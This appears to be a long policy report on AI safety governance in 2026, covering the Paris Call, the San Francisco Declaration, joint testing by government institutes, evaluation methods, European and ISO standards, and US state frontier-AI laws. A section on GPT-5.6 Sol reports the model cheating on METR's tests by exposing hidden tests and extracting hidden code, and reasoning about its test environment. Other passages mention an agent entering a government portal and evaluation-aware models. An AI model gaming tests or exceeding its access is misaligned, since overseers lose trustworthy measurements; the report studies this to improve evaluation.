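The Paris Call has no deadlines, no secretariat and no sanctions. The lack of a secretariat may matter most in the first year, when somebody has to design the standard format, run the repository and follow up on late contributions. The OECD did comparable work for the G7's Hiroshima code, and the first reports still took almost eighteen months.

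The Paris Call assigns no role to the OECD and does not mention it, although OECD representatives attended the meeting. The connection is indirect. The signatories cite the Hiroshima process and want to build on existing arrangements for reporting and classifying incidents, and the OECD's reporting framework and incident definitions would both fit that description. Seven of the nine governments that have signed are OECD members. The other two, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, might reasonably want a say in any body that ran the repository.

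### Who signed and why

Official pages give different lists of signatories because more governments signed after the first announcement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch government's list of 10 November is the latest:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
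- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

The additions are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list, is missing from the Dutch one, with no explanation on either page. The Dutch page also omits the civil society organisations.

BetaKit reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. Bessent took part in the meeting for the United States. Every other government that the French presidency listed as taking part had signed by the next day. Google DeepMind and Meta had already sent senior people to the Évian lunch in June. Germany and Italy have not signed either, although a developer from each country has. dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* reports that the attendance list included no official EU representative.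 This is a notable gap because the EU has the most extensive binding rules for these models.

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the Paris Call too weak, and notes that the text contains no shared risk limits. Such a limit would be a level of danger at which every developer had to hold a model back. The Hiroshima code has no shared limits either. The criticism is accurate, although a text with firm limits would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

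The signatories gave various reasons for joining. Macron stressed the risks to collective security and wanted to turn "a shared understanding" into commitments, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute and said he plans to make AI prominent in Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but added that countries could supervise models in different ways. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports Burnham's and Takaichi's positions, and also that Stubb approved of including business leaders in the discussion.

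Companies also have an interest in the text. It links clearer liability laws to "legal certainty" for AI companies, and a common evaluation framework could spare them from running different tests for each government. A developer that already allows outside testing, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, gives up little by promising to continue.

### What the United States signed instead

On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All of them belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025.

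The declaration concerns the security of AI technology more than the safety of AI models. Its signatories want to protect sensitive technologies, including the materials, components and knowledge needed to make them, from theft and smuggling. They also want to protect the ports, power supplies, communications and computer networks that AI depends on. Security and safety overlap because a stolen model can be dangerous, but a developer could prevent every theft and still release a model that helps people build weapons.

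The State Department's announcement, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), lists five proposed working groups on pro-innovation policies, AI adoption in important sectors, supply chain cooperation, security hubs, and AI security and resilience. None has model testing or incident reporting as its stated subject, though the last could cover them. The groups would give the signatories a way to continue cooperating, which the Paris Call lacks.

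The next table compares some of the governments involved, based on the initial signatories of the September and San Francisco declarations and the Paris list of 10 November.

| Government | September declaration | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom, Japan | No | Yes | Yes |
| France | No | Yes | No |
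| Canada, Norway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |
| India, South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No | No |

No government appears on all three lists. Some gaps may close, since the first two texts are open to new signatories. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were also expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The UK and Japan evidently see no conflict between protecting AI technology with the United States and developing common tests with France. When asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI.

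### Why governments want shared tests but no shared regulator

A shared test gives each government information and lets that government decide how to use it, while a common regulator would take over part of that decision. Takaichi's remark about different ways of supervising models reflects a concern about losing this control, and Trump's attack on "globalist" regulation expresses it much more strongly. The Paris Call relies on national authorities, which probably made it easier for governments with very different laws to sign.

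Dependence on American models is another reason for caution. Zach Meyers, of the Brussels think tank CERRE, told AP that the June directive showed how losing access to them could leave Europe, Canada and others in "an extremely vulnerable position". A paper by Bengio and others had already warned in 2025 that countries without their own frontier models or computing hardware would have to choose between "dependence and weakness", as quoted in Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025).

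Shared tests appeal to such a country because they show what a foreign model can do before hospitals and ministries rely on it. A shared regulator would be riskier. If it rejected an American model, its members could lose access to that model while other countries kept it. If the United States led the regulator, the US government would have another way to decide who gets access.

Rivalry between the United States and China makes a common regulator even harder to create. Inspectors would need to examine models and test results that both governments regard as strategic secrets. According to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Both countries might in principle accept a rule that slowed them equally, but each would have to trust the other not to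 train models in secret, because outsiders can't yet verify how much computation a developer has used.

Poorer countries have different priorities. The September declaration calls for stronger oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. A government with no frontier developer on its territory gains little from the power to license one, and it may fear that rules written by richer countries would make models more expensive or delay their arrival. It gains more from test results it can use without building a laboratory.

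Harm from AI crosses borders more easily than a government's legal powers do, which is still a good argument for a common regulator. Australia had no authority over an internal test at an American company, and a shared test of released models would not have prevented the Medicare breach either. The Paris Call allows national authorities to recognise safety standards as well as write them, so a small country could adopt the British institute's tests without joining an international regulator. Its officials would first need good reason to believe that those tests work.

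## How government institutes build common tests

A test can support a safety standard only if two laboratories that run it on the same model get roughly the same result, which is still difficult to achieve. Nine countries and the EU have worked on this problem together since November 2024, and their joint exercises have shown how much a score can depend on test settings that rarely appear in headlines.

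### From a named risk to a decision

An evaluator has to settle seven things to turn a worry about AI into a usable rule. The table uses a hypothetical case in which a government fears that unskilled criminals will use a model to attack hospitals.

| Step | What someone has to settle | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who could cause which harm, and how the model would help | An unskilled criminal breaks into a hospital's network |
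| Task set | Which tasks stand in for that harm | 40 practice break-ins on copies of hospital software |
| Elicitation | How to get the model's best performance | Instructions, tools, working time, safeguards on or off |
| Scoring | What counts as success | Reaching the patient records without human help |
| Uncertainty | How far chance could have moved the result | 40% solved, with a plausible range of 25% to 55% |
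| Threshold | Which result is too dangerous | 50% solved |
| Decision | What happens next | Release, or a delay until the safeguards improve |

The hospital model passes if the rule uses the estimate but fails if it uses the top of the range. More testing would narrow the range, but a laboratory can't decide how much risk a government should accept.

METR assessed two threats from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that it could automate AI research and that it could replicate itself outside its developer's control. It estimated the model's time horizon (the length of task at which it succeeds half the time) at 162 minutes, within a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

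The task set is the first part of a common test to stop being useful. A benchmark is "saturated" when it can no longer distinguish between the best models, as happened to much of FrontierMath in little more than a year. Evaluators can keep questions private so that models are less likely to memorise the answers, but then another laboratory can't repeat the test unless the evaluators share the questions.

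Elicitation is harder to standardise, because a score partly measures the software around the model. An agent needs a harness, a program that passes it instructions, gives it tools and carries out its commands. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), prompt formats, settings and the environment a model runs in are "part of what is being measured".

Two laboratories that test a model of the same name may not be testing the same thing. Companies that host a model can limit how much text it takes in, or store its weights less precisely. The institutes' shared guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that the model may then have materially different capabilities. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

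An evaluator can also reword the instructions so many times that a model does better on the tasks at hand but no better on others. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the tasks into separate sets. It suggests, as a starting point, exploring with two to five tasks, adjusting settings on 70–80% of the total, and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final result.

Scoring can matter just as much. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a task on each attempt. Its average score is 10%. If the evaluator instead counts the task as solved when any of k attempts succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the expected score is

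1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. With ten attempts, the score is about 65%. Both figures are correct. The average suits a hospital that wants to know whether the model does reliable work, while the higher figure suits a threat model in which an attacker can keep trying and only has to succeed once.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can change a real model's result. In an evaluation published on 26 June 2026, METR (2026) gave it a set of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set had more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

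METR caught the model cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

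| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in all three cases. A law that applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week, would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard method but would cover it under the other two.

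Counting an attempt as a failure when the model steals the answer seems natural, because the model hasn't done the work, but it may have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with long programming jobs it never did. Excluding such attempts is a compromise, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. As a result, the upper end of the middle interval exceeds five years of full-time work.

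METR's standard method is probably the best of the three for measuring honest work, but the cheating may be the more important finding for a threat model about loss of control. A standard would have to define cheating and set the exact wording of the instructions, because METR believes the wording can affect how often a model cheats.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but another laboratory could not reproduce it by rerunning METR's test.

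The terms of METR's access also limited the evaluation. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without the usual guardrails and let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out while working. In return, METR accepted a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says that it understood the review to be about confidential information and that it changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block risk conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

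### The network of institutes

A government institute depends less on a developer's goodwill for its funding, but it often still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The institutes' network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

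The British science department (DSIT) reported in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the network's members renamed it NAAIMES at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and that the UK became its coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", as do the new names of the British and American institutes. The network now aims to develop internationally recognised ways to measure advanced AI, so that governments and businesses can adopt it with confidence. Its guide uses a hiring application as an example.

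The change affects priorities more than methods, since a careless test is misleading whether it covers hiring or hacking. Members also bring national aims to the work. CAISI, the American institute, promised in NIST (2026) to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

### What the joint exercises found

In its first exercise, in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested one model on two evaluation platforms, Inspect and Moonshot. Members documented their methods to see how differences in method affected the results. The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes learned from these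 early exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

The third exercise tested AI agents, and the network published its results on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led one of its two parts, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools. Two models acted as agents in nine languages, including English, Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people then checked those judgments.

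UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tests, slightly more often than in other languages overall. The best rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise that used conversations, the best rates reached about 99%. The institutes treat this comparison cautiously because the two exercises used different models and topics.

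The more useful finding for a standard is that one judge model disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages, the judge models were more lenient than the reviewers. At the extreme, if every disagreement by the first judge were a mistaken pass, an agent that was safe 40% of the time would score 63%. The institutes concluded that judge models can't yet reliably replace people in tests of an agent's behaviour.

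The second part covered cyber attacks. Institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and Intercode. They began with a common set-up of ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

- Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's accuracy but barely affected the other's.
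- Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no additional successes.
- Changing a single tool or prompt had no significant effect on overall success.
- The models had met bugs in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed.

The last result shows that a reassuring score can come from a broken test. The bugs may have led the institutes to underestimate what these two models could do, although the tasks were still solvable and a stronger model would probably have found a way around the bugs.

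UK AISI's summary does not give the figure a standards committee would most want, which is how closely the three institutes' scores matched under the common set-up. The exercise also involved few models and had limited statistical power. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although most leading developers are American.

### The guide of July 2026

NAAIMES completed its first guide to good practice around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. NAAIMES advises them to first define what they want to measure, run each task several times, report the uncertainty, keep full logs, and check automatic judges against human ones. The guide builds on a draft that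 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, opened for public comment until the end of March.

The guide best covers the steps between building a test and interpreting its results. It doesn't explain how to do either, so a government can't use it to decide where to set a threshold. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave, all of which are among the most important safety tests.

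Agents are also outside its scope, although many of its recommendations apply to them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says agents are hard to evaluate partly because each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation.

To deal with cheating, NAAIMES recommends cutting off internet access where a task doesn't need it, isolating the test environment and scanning transcripts for suspicious behaviour. It gives less guidance on models that recognise they are being tested and behave differently. Evaluators should report any case in which the model mentions the test, but a model that says nothing may also have noticed, and measuring this unspoken awareness is still a research problem.

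A model's awareness that it is being tested is a more serious problem than disagreement between laboratories, because repeating the test doesn't reveal it. Ten institutes could run the same test, get the same reassuring result and all be wrong about how the model behaves in use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. The openness of the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, since OpenAI had caught and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. Checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't normally get before a release.

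Secrecy is another obstacle. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would have evaluators withhold sets of cyber tasks, successful ways around safeguards and details about weapons. This is sensible because a published test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen could itself help someone make one. But the most alarming results will then be the hardest for outsiders to check, and the public repository that governments and developers promised in Paris in November 2026 will have the same gap. Institutes could repeat one another's secret tests if their governments trust each other with the material.

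### A roadmap published by the OECD

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* is a broader plan by Lee Tiedrich, a professor and consultant. It appeared on the OECD's site on 31 July 2026 with a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the organisation's views. The steps include balancing common methods with tailored ones, testing throughout a system's life, building a supply of qualified examiners, and adapting tests to different companies and settings.

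Work on common methods is the furthest along, thanks to the NAAIMES guide and the NIST draft, though neither is binding. Work on tailoring tests has also begun. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* explains how to test a complete product in the setting where people will use it. For example, a bank's chatbot may have access to customer accounts, and a test of the underlying model would miss that access.

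Testing throughout a system's life is less advanced. The joint exercises examined models at a single point, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) points out that a test can't predict what will happen once someone modifies the model. Developers could also test models during training and internal use, which would have been relevant to the Medicare breach, but outside evaluators need their help to do so.

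Several governments are trying to increase the supply of examiners. The UK's DSIT has published a plan for the market, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. In May 2026, NIST relaunched a consortium with six working groups, including one on testing and one on the science of evaluation. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST has published no record of what the original consortium achieved and will admit new members with relevant skills on a first-come, first-served basis. Customers still have no internationally recognised way to judge an examiner's quality. NPR also describes possible conflicts of interest between evaluators and the companies they assess.

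Most institutes could not stop a model's release even with a complete set of good tests, though the EU's AI Office could use the results to enforce the AI Act.

### How fast shared methods change

Supporters of shared methods argue that institutes can revise them faster than a parliament can amend a statute. The token limit is a good example. In July 2025, the institutes found almost no benefit in going beyond 2.5 million tokens, but warned that this might not hold for more capable models. The NAAIMES guide cites separate work in which the UK institute reported higher success rates in cyber tasks with larger token budgets. If a law had fixed the limit at 2.5 million, tests could have missed dangerous capabilities until legislators changed it, whereas an evaluator can raise the limit the same day.

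The joint exercises also went quickly. The network completed three in about eight months, roughly the time the EU needed to pass the Omnibus. Agreeing on guidance took much longer. The first guide came out twenty months after the network began, about as long as California took to get from the introduction of SB 1047, which its governor vetoed, to the signing of SB 53. At the July meeting, a year after the results on agents, members were still planning guidance on the subject. If the length of task that models could handle doubled every four months, it would have grown eightfold in that year.

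This comparison is a little unfair to the institutes, because writing a first guide takes more work than revising it, and they had to develop much of the science along the way. But nobody has yet shown that ten members can agree on a revision quickly. METR didn't need anyone else to agree, so it could reject its own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same report that announced them.

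## Technical standards and the laws that rely on them

A legislature can put a rule's aim in law and leave the details to a technical document that experts can revise without another vote. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. Its laws set "essential requirements", for instance that a high-risk AI system must be appropriately accurate, and technical standards explain how to meet them. This should suit AI, because the requirement for accuracy will outlast any particular way of measuring it. But the first European standard for the AI Act took nearly 41 months from the Commission's request to legal effect, slightly longer than the Act itself took from proposal to entry into force.

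### From proposal to publication at ISO

ISO usually takes about three years to produce a standard. In the committee that writes its AI standards, each participating country votes through its national standards body.

| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries vote on whether to start, and at least five must promise experts | Up to three months |
| Working drafts | A group of experts writes and rewrites the text | Often a year or so |
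| Committee draft | Countries on the committee send comments, sometimes in several rounds | Two to four months a round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies can vote; the draft needs two-thirds of the voting committee members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | Three months, plus time to deal with comments |
| Final draft | Countries vote yes or no; ISO can skip this if the enquiry led to no technical changes | Two months |
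| Publication | ISO edits and sells the standard | A few weeks |

The votes and comment periods together take about a year. Experts spend the rest of the time writing the text and settling objections, so quicker votes alone would not shorten the process much. ISO reviews each published standard at least every five years.

If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months, it grows about 500-fold in the three years ISO takes to produce a standard. A detailed test of a model's abilities could be useless by the time ISO published it. This delay matters much less for a standard on how a company should organise its work, which is what ISO's best-known AI standard covers.

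### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular checks through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. The organisation sets objectives, assesses its risks, and chooses safeguards from a list, giving reasons for any it leaves out. It then checks whether the system works and corrects any faults. A certification firm can audit the system and issue a certificate.

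The certificate covers the organisation's procedures, not the safety of its models. Suppose two developers find that their models can help an amateur break into a hospital network. One withholds its model, while the other decides the risk is acceptable, records its reasons and releases its model. Both could keep their certificates. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. The certificate is some evidence that the company manages its work in an orderly way, but a customer couldn't use it to judge whether Anthropic's later Mythos model was dangerous.

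The European Commission considered using the standard for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It rejected the idea because the standard and the Act have different aims and concepts of risk, according to its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. A company that sells hiring software could meet its own objectives even if the software treated applicants unfairly.

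ISO/IEC 42001 also had practical gaps. A comparison by BSI (2026), Britain's national standards body, finds nothing in it that meets the Act's requirements on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. Many of the standard's safeguards are optional. The Commission therefore asked for a new European standard.

### NIST's framework and agent standards

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary, free to read and organised around four activities. A hospital introducing a chatbot would first "govern" by deciding who is responsible for it. It would then "map" where patients might use the chatbot and how it could hurt them, "measure" those risks with tests, and "manage" them by fixing or withdrawing the chatbot. The framework sets no pass mark, and NIST issues no certificates for following it.

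A state law can give NIST's advice legal effect. Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company that finds and corrects its own violation can have a defence if it substantially follows the latest version of NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. When NIST revises the guidance, the requirements for this defence change without a vote in the Texas legislature.

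Tying a law to an outside standard is probably the fastest way to keep the law up to date, but it gives whoever controls the standard influence over the law's content. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Those changes did not come from new technical evidence, and a state that relies automatically on a federal document accepts political revisions along with technical ones.

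In early 2026, CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre, asked companies and researchers for advice on securing AI agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative aims to support industry-led standards, develop open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and study agents' security and identity. An identity standard would let a website find out whose agent is visiting and what the owner has authorised it to do. This might have helped Australia when an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal, but only if the agent had identified itself, and an agent that breaks into a server can't be relied on to do that.

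### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

European AI standards start with a formal request from the European Commission, which sent one to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, had existed since June 2021. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Commission replaced the request with an amended version in 2025, after the AI Act became law.

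National standards bodies appoint the experts who write the drafts. Commission officials attend the meetings and explain the law but do not write the text. A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where anyone affected can comment, and then to approval and publication. The Commission then checks whether the standard meets the Act's requirements and, if it does, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's official record of legislation.

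Only this last step, the citation, gives a standard legal effect. A provider that follows a standard gets the presumption of conformity only once the standard has been cited.

EN 18286, a quality management standard for providers of high-risk systems, was the first to complete the process. The dates come from the Commission, CEN-CENELEC, iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18286* and *Artificial intelligence*, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

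| Step | Date | Months after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | May 2023 | 0 |
| Original deadline for the standards | April 2025 | 23 |
| Draft enters public enquiry | 30 October 2025 | 29 |
| Approval vote closes | 11 June 2026 | 37 |
| Publication | July 2026 | 38 |
| Legal effect, after citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | 41 |

The draft became public six months after the original deadline for the finished standard. The remaining steps took less than a year, so most of the delay came from writing the text.

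EN 18286 gives companies concrete requirements for governance, documentation and control over a system's life, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything". But the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17 of the EU AI Act, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) points out. A company that follows the standard still has to show by other means that its hiring software, for example, is accurate, uses suitable data and allows proper human oversight.

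In early December 2026, EN 18286 still appeared to be the only standard cited for the AI Act. The postponed duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months to go from public enquiry to citation. At the same pace, a standard that entered enquiry in December 2026 would be cited around the end of November 2027. Companies would have a few days to rely on it before their duties began, though they could start preparing earlier from the published text.

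These standards would not govern frontier models even if they were all finished, because the current standardisation request concerns high-risk systems. A frontier model may be part of such a system, but no harmonised standard covers the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

### Why the European standards were late

Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, gives several reasons for the delay. The timetable was tight from the start. JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and it works by consensus. The Commission also asked for standards on matters that had no settled technical practice. Inventing a method and persuading everyone to accept it takes a committee much longer than writing down one that most engineers already use.

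The law was also unfinished when the work began, because the Commission sent its request more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet Article 17, so the committee could not simply adopt it. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

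In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the final vote, and comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version.

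Critics said that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken consensus. According to the law firm CMS, some of the people drafting the standards thought the faster procedure could seriously harm the work. Their concern is reasonable because a company or trade union that takes part in the enquiry may not get an answer to its objection until after the standard has legal effect. But the alternative was to impose legal duties on companies without any standards, or to postpone those duties again.

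Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission bypass the committee and write its own "common specifications" if suitable standards are missing. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead. Officials writing the specifications would have faced many of the same technical questions as the committee, with fewer specialists to answer them.

The European experience is poor evidence that standards are faster than law, at least for a first edition. Revisions could be quicker because they start from an existing text, but a new edition of EN 18286 would still need an enquiry, a Commission review and a new citation. If those steps took as long as they did the first time, they would take almost a year, not counting drafting. By comparison, the Omnibus amended the AI Act in about eight months, under an urgent deadline.

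### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI much faster. Work began at the end of September 2024, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. This was still ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

The procedure explains much of the speed. The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead four working groups. Nearly a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, could comment on three drafts. The experts decided what to change without needing a vote of national bodies. The Commission and the member states then confirmed that the code was adequate. A company could lobby against a clause or refuse to sign the code, but it couldn't delay the text by withholding consent, as a country can at the OECD.

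The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to examine four risks in particular: loss of control, offensive cyber capability, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test the model, and report the results to the AI Office. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

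Unlike the OECD's incident form, the chapter sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which run from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health or property. But nobody has agreed on an acceptable level of risk, so no technical standard sets one yet, and the code leaves the decision to the developer, subject to the AI Office's view.

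About 25 companies had signed the code when the duties began in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the code changes how a company proves that it obeys the law, but not its duties. A signatory can point to the code, and the Commission concentrates on checking whether it keeps its commitments. The Commission can also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that hasn't signed has to explain its own methods and can expect more questions. Signing does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which the Commission's FAQ describes as unique to harmonised standards.

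The code therefore partly makes up for the slow development of standards. It exists because a public authority was willing to choose the drafters and settle disputes, but it carries less legal weight than the standards, partly because national standards bodies have not approved it.

### Companies' own frameworks in American state law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws without waiting for a standards committee. These laws require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies this requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the framework must describe how the developer approaches national and international standards and "industry-consensus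 best practices".

SB 53 doesn't require developers to adopt any particular standard. A company could explain that it considered ISO/IEC 42001 and chose a different method. But once a company publishes its framework, it must by law follow it and can be fined if it doesn't. The state can therefore enforce commitments that the legislature didn't have to write.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, both come into force in January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template. They differ more in how each state checks on companies.

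| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

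New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, against California's usual fifteen days.

The Illinois audit requirement is the biggest change. Developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, a duty with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the auditor checks compliance with the Act's requirements on safety frameworks. Developers must also report how much outside evaluators helped assess a model's catastrophic risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

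These audits would detect a developer's breach of its own safety framework more reliably than a weakness in the framework, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls them safety audits of frontier models, which may lead readers to expect too much. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test for cyber capability before release and to withhold any model that scores above 80%. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the test and kept to the limit, but the developer can still pass if 80% is far too high.

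SB 53 lets each regulated company write the details of its own framework, which it can revise faster than any committee or parliament could, but competition may push companies to weaken those details. The law requires companies to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a company relaxes its rules.

### California's rules for auditors

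On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on the people who check AI systems. One of them, SB 813, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for them. The agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

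An auditor can accept payment from the company it assesses, but only at a reasonable market rate and never on terms that depend on the result. It must also stay free of that company's control. Once designated, it has to report each year on its methods and funding, and the agency must have a procedure for suspending or ending a designation.

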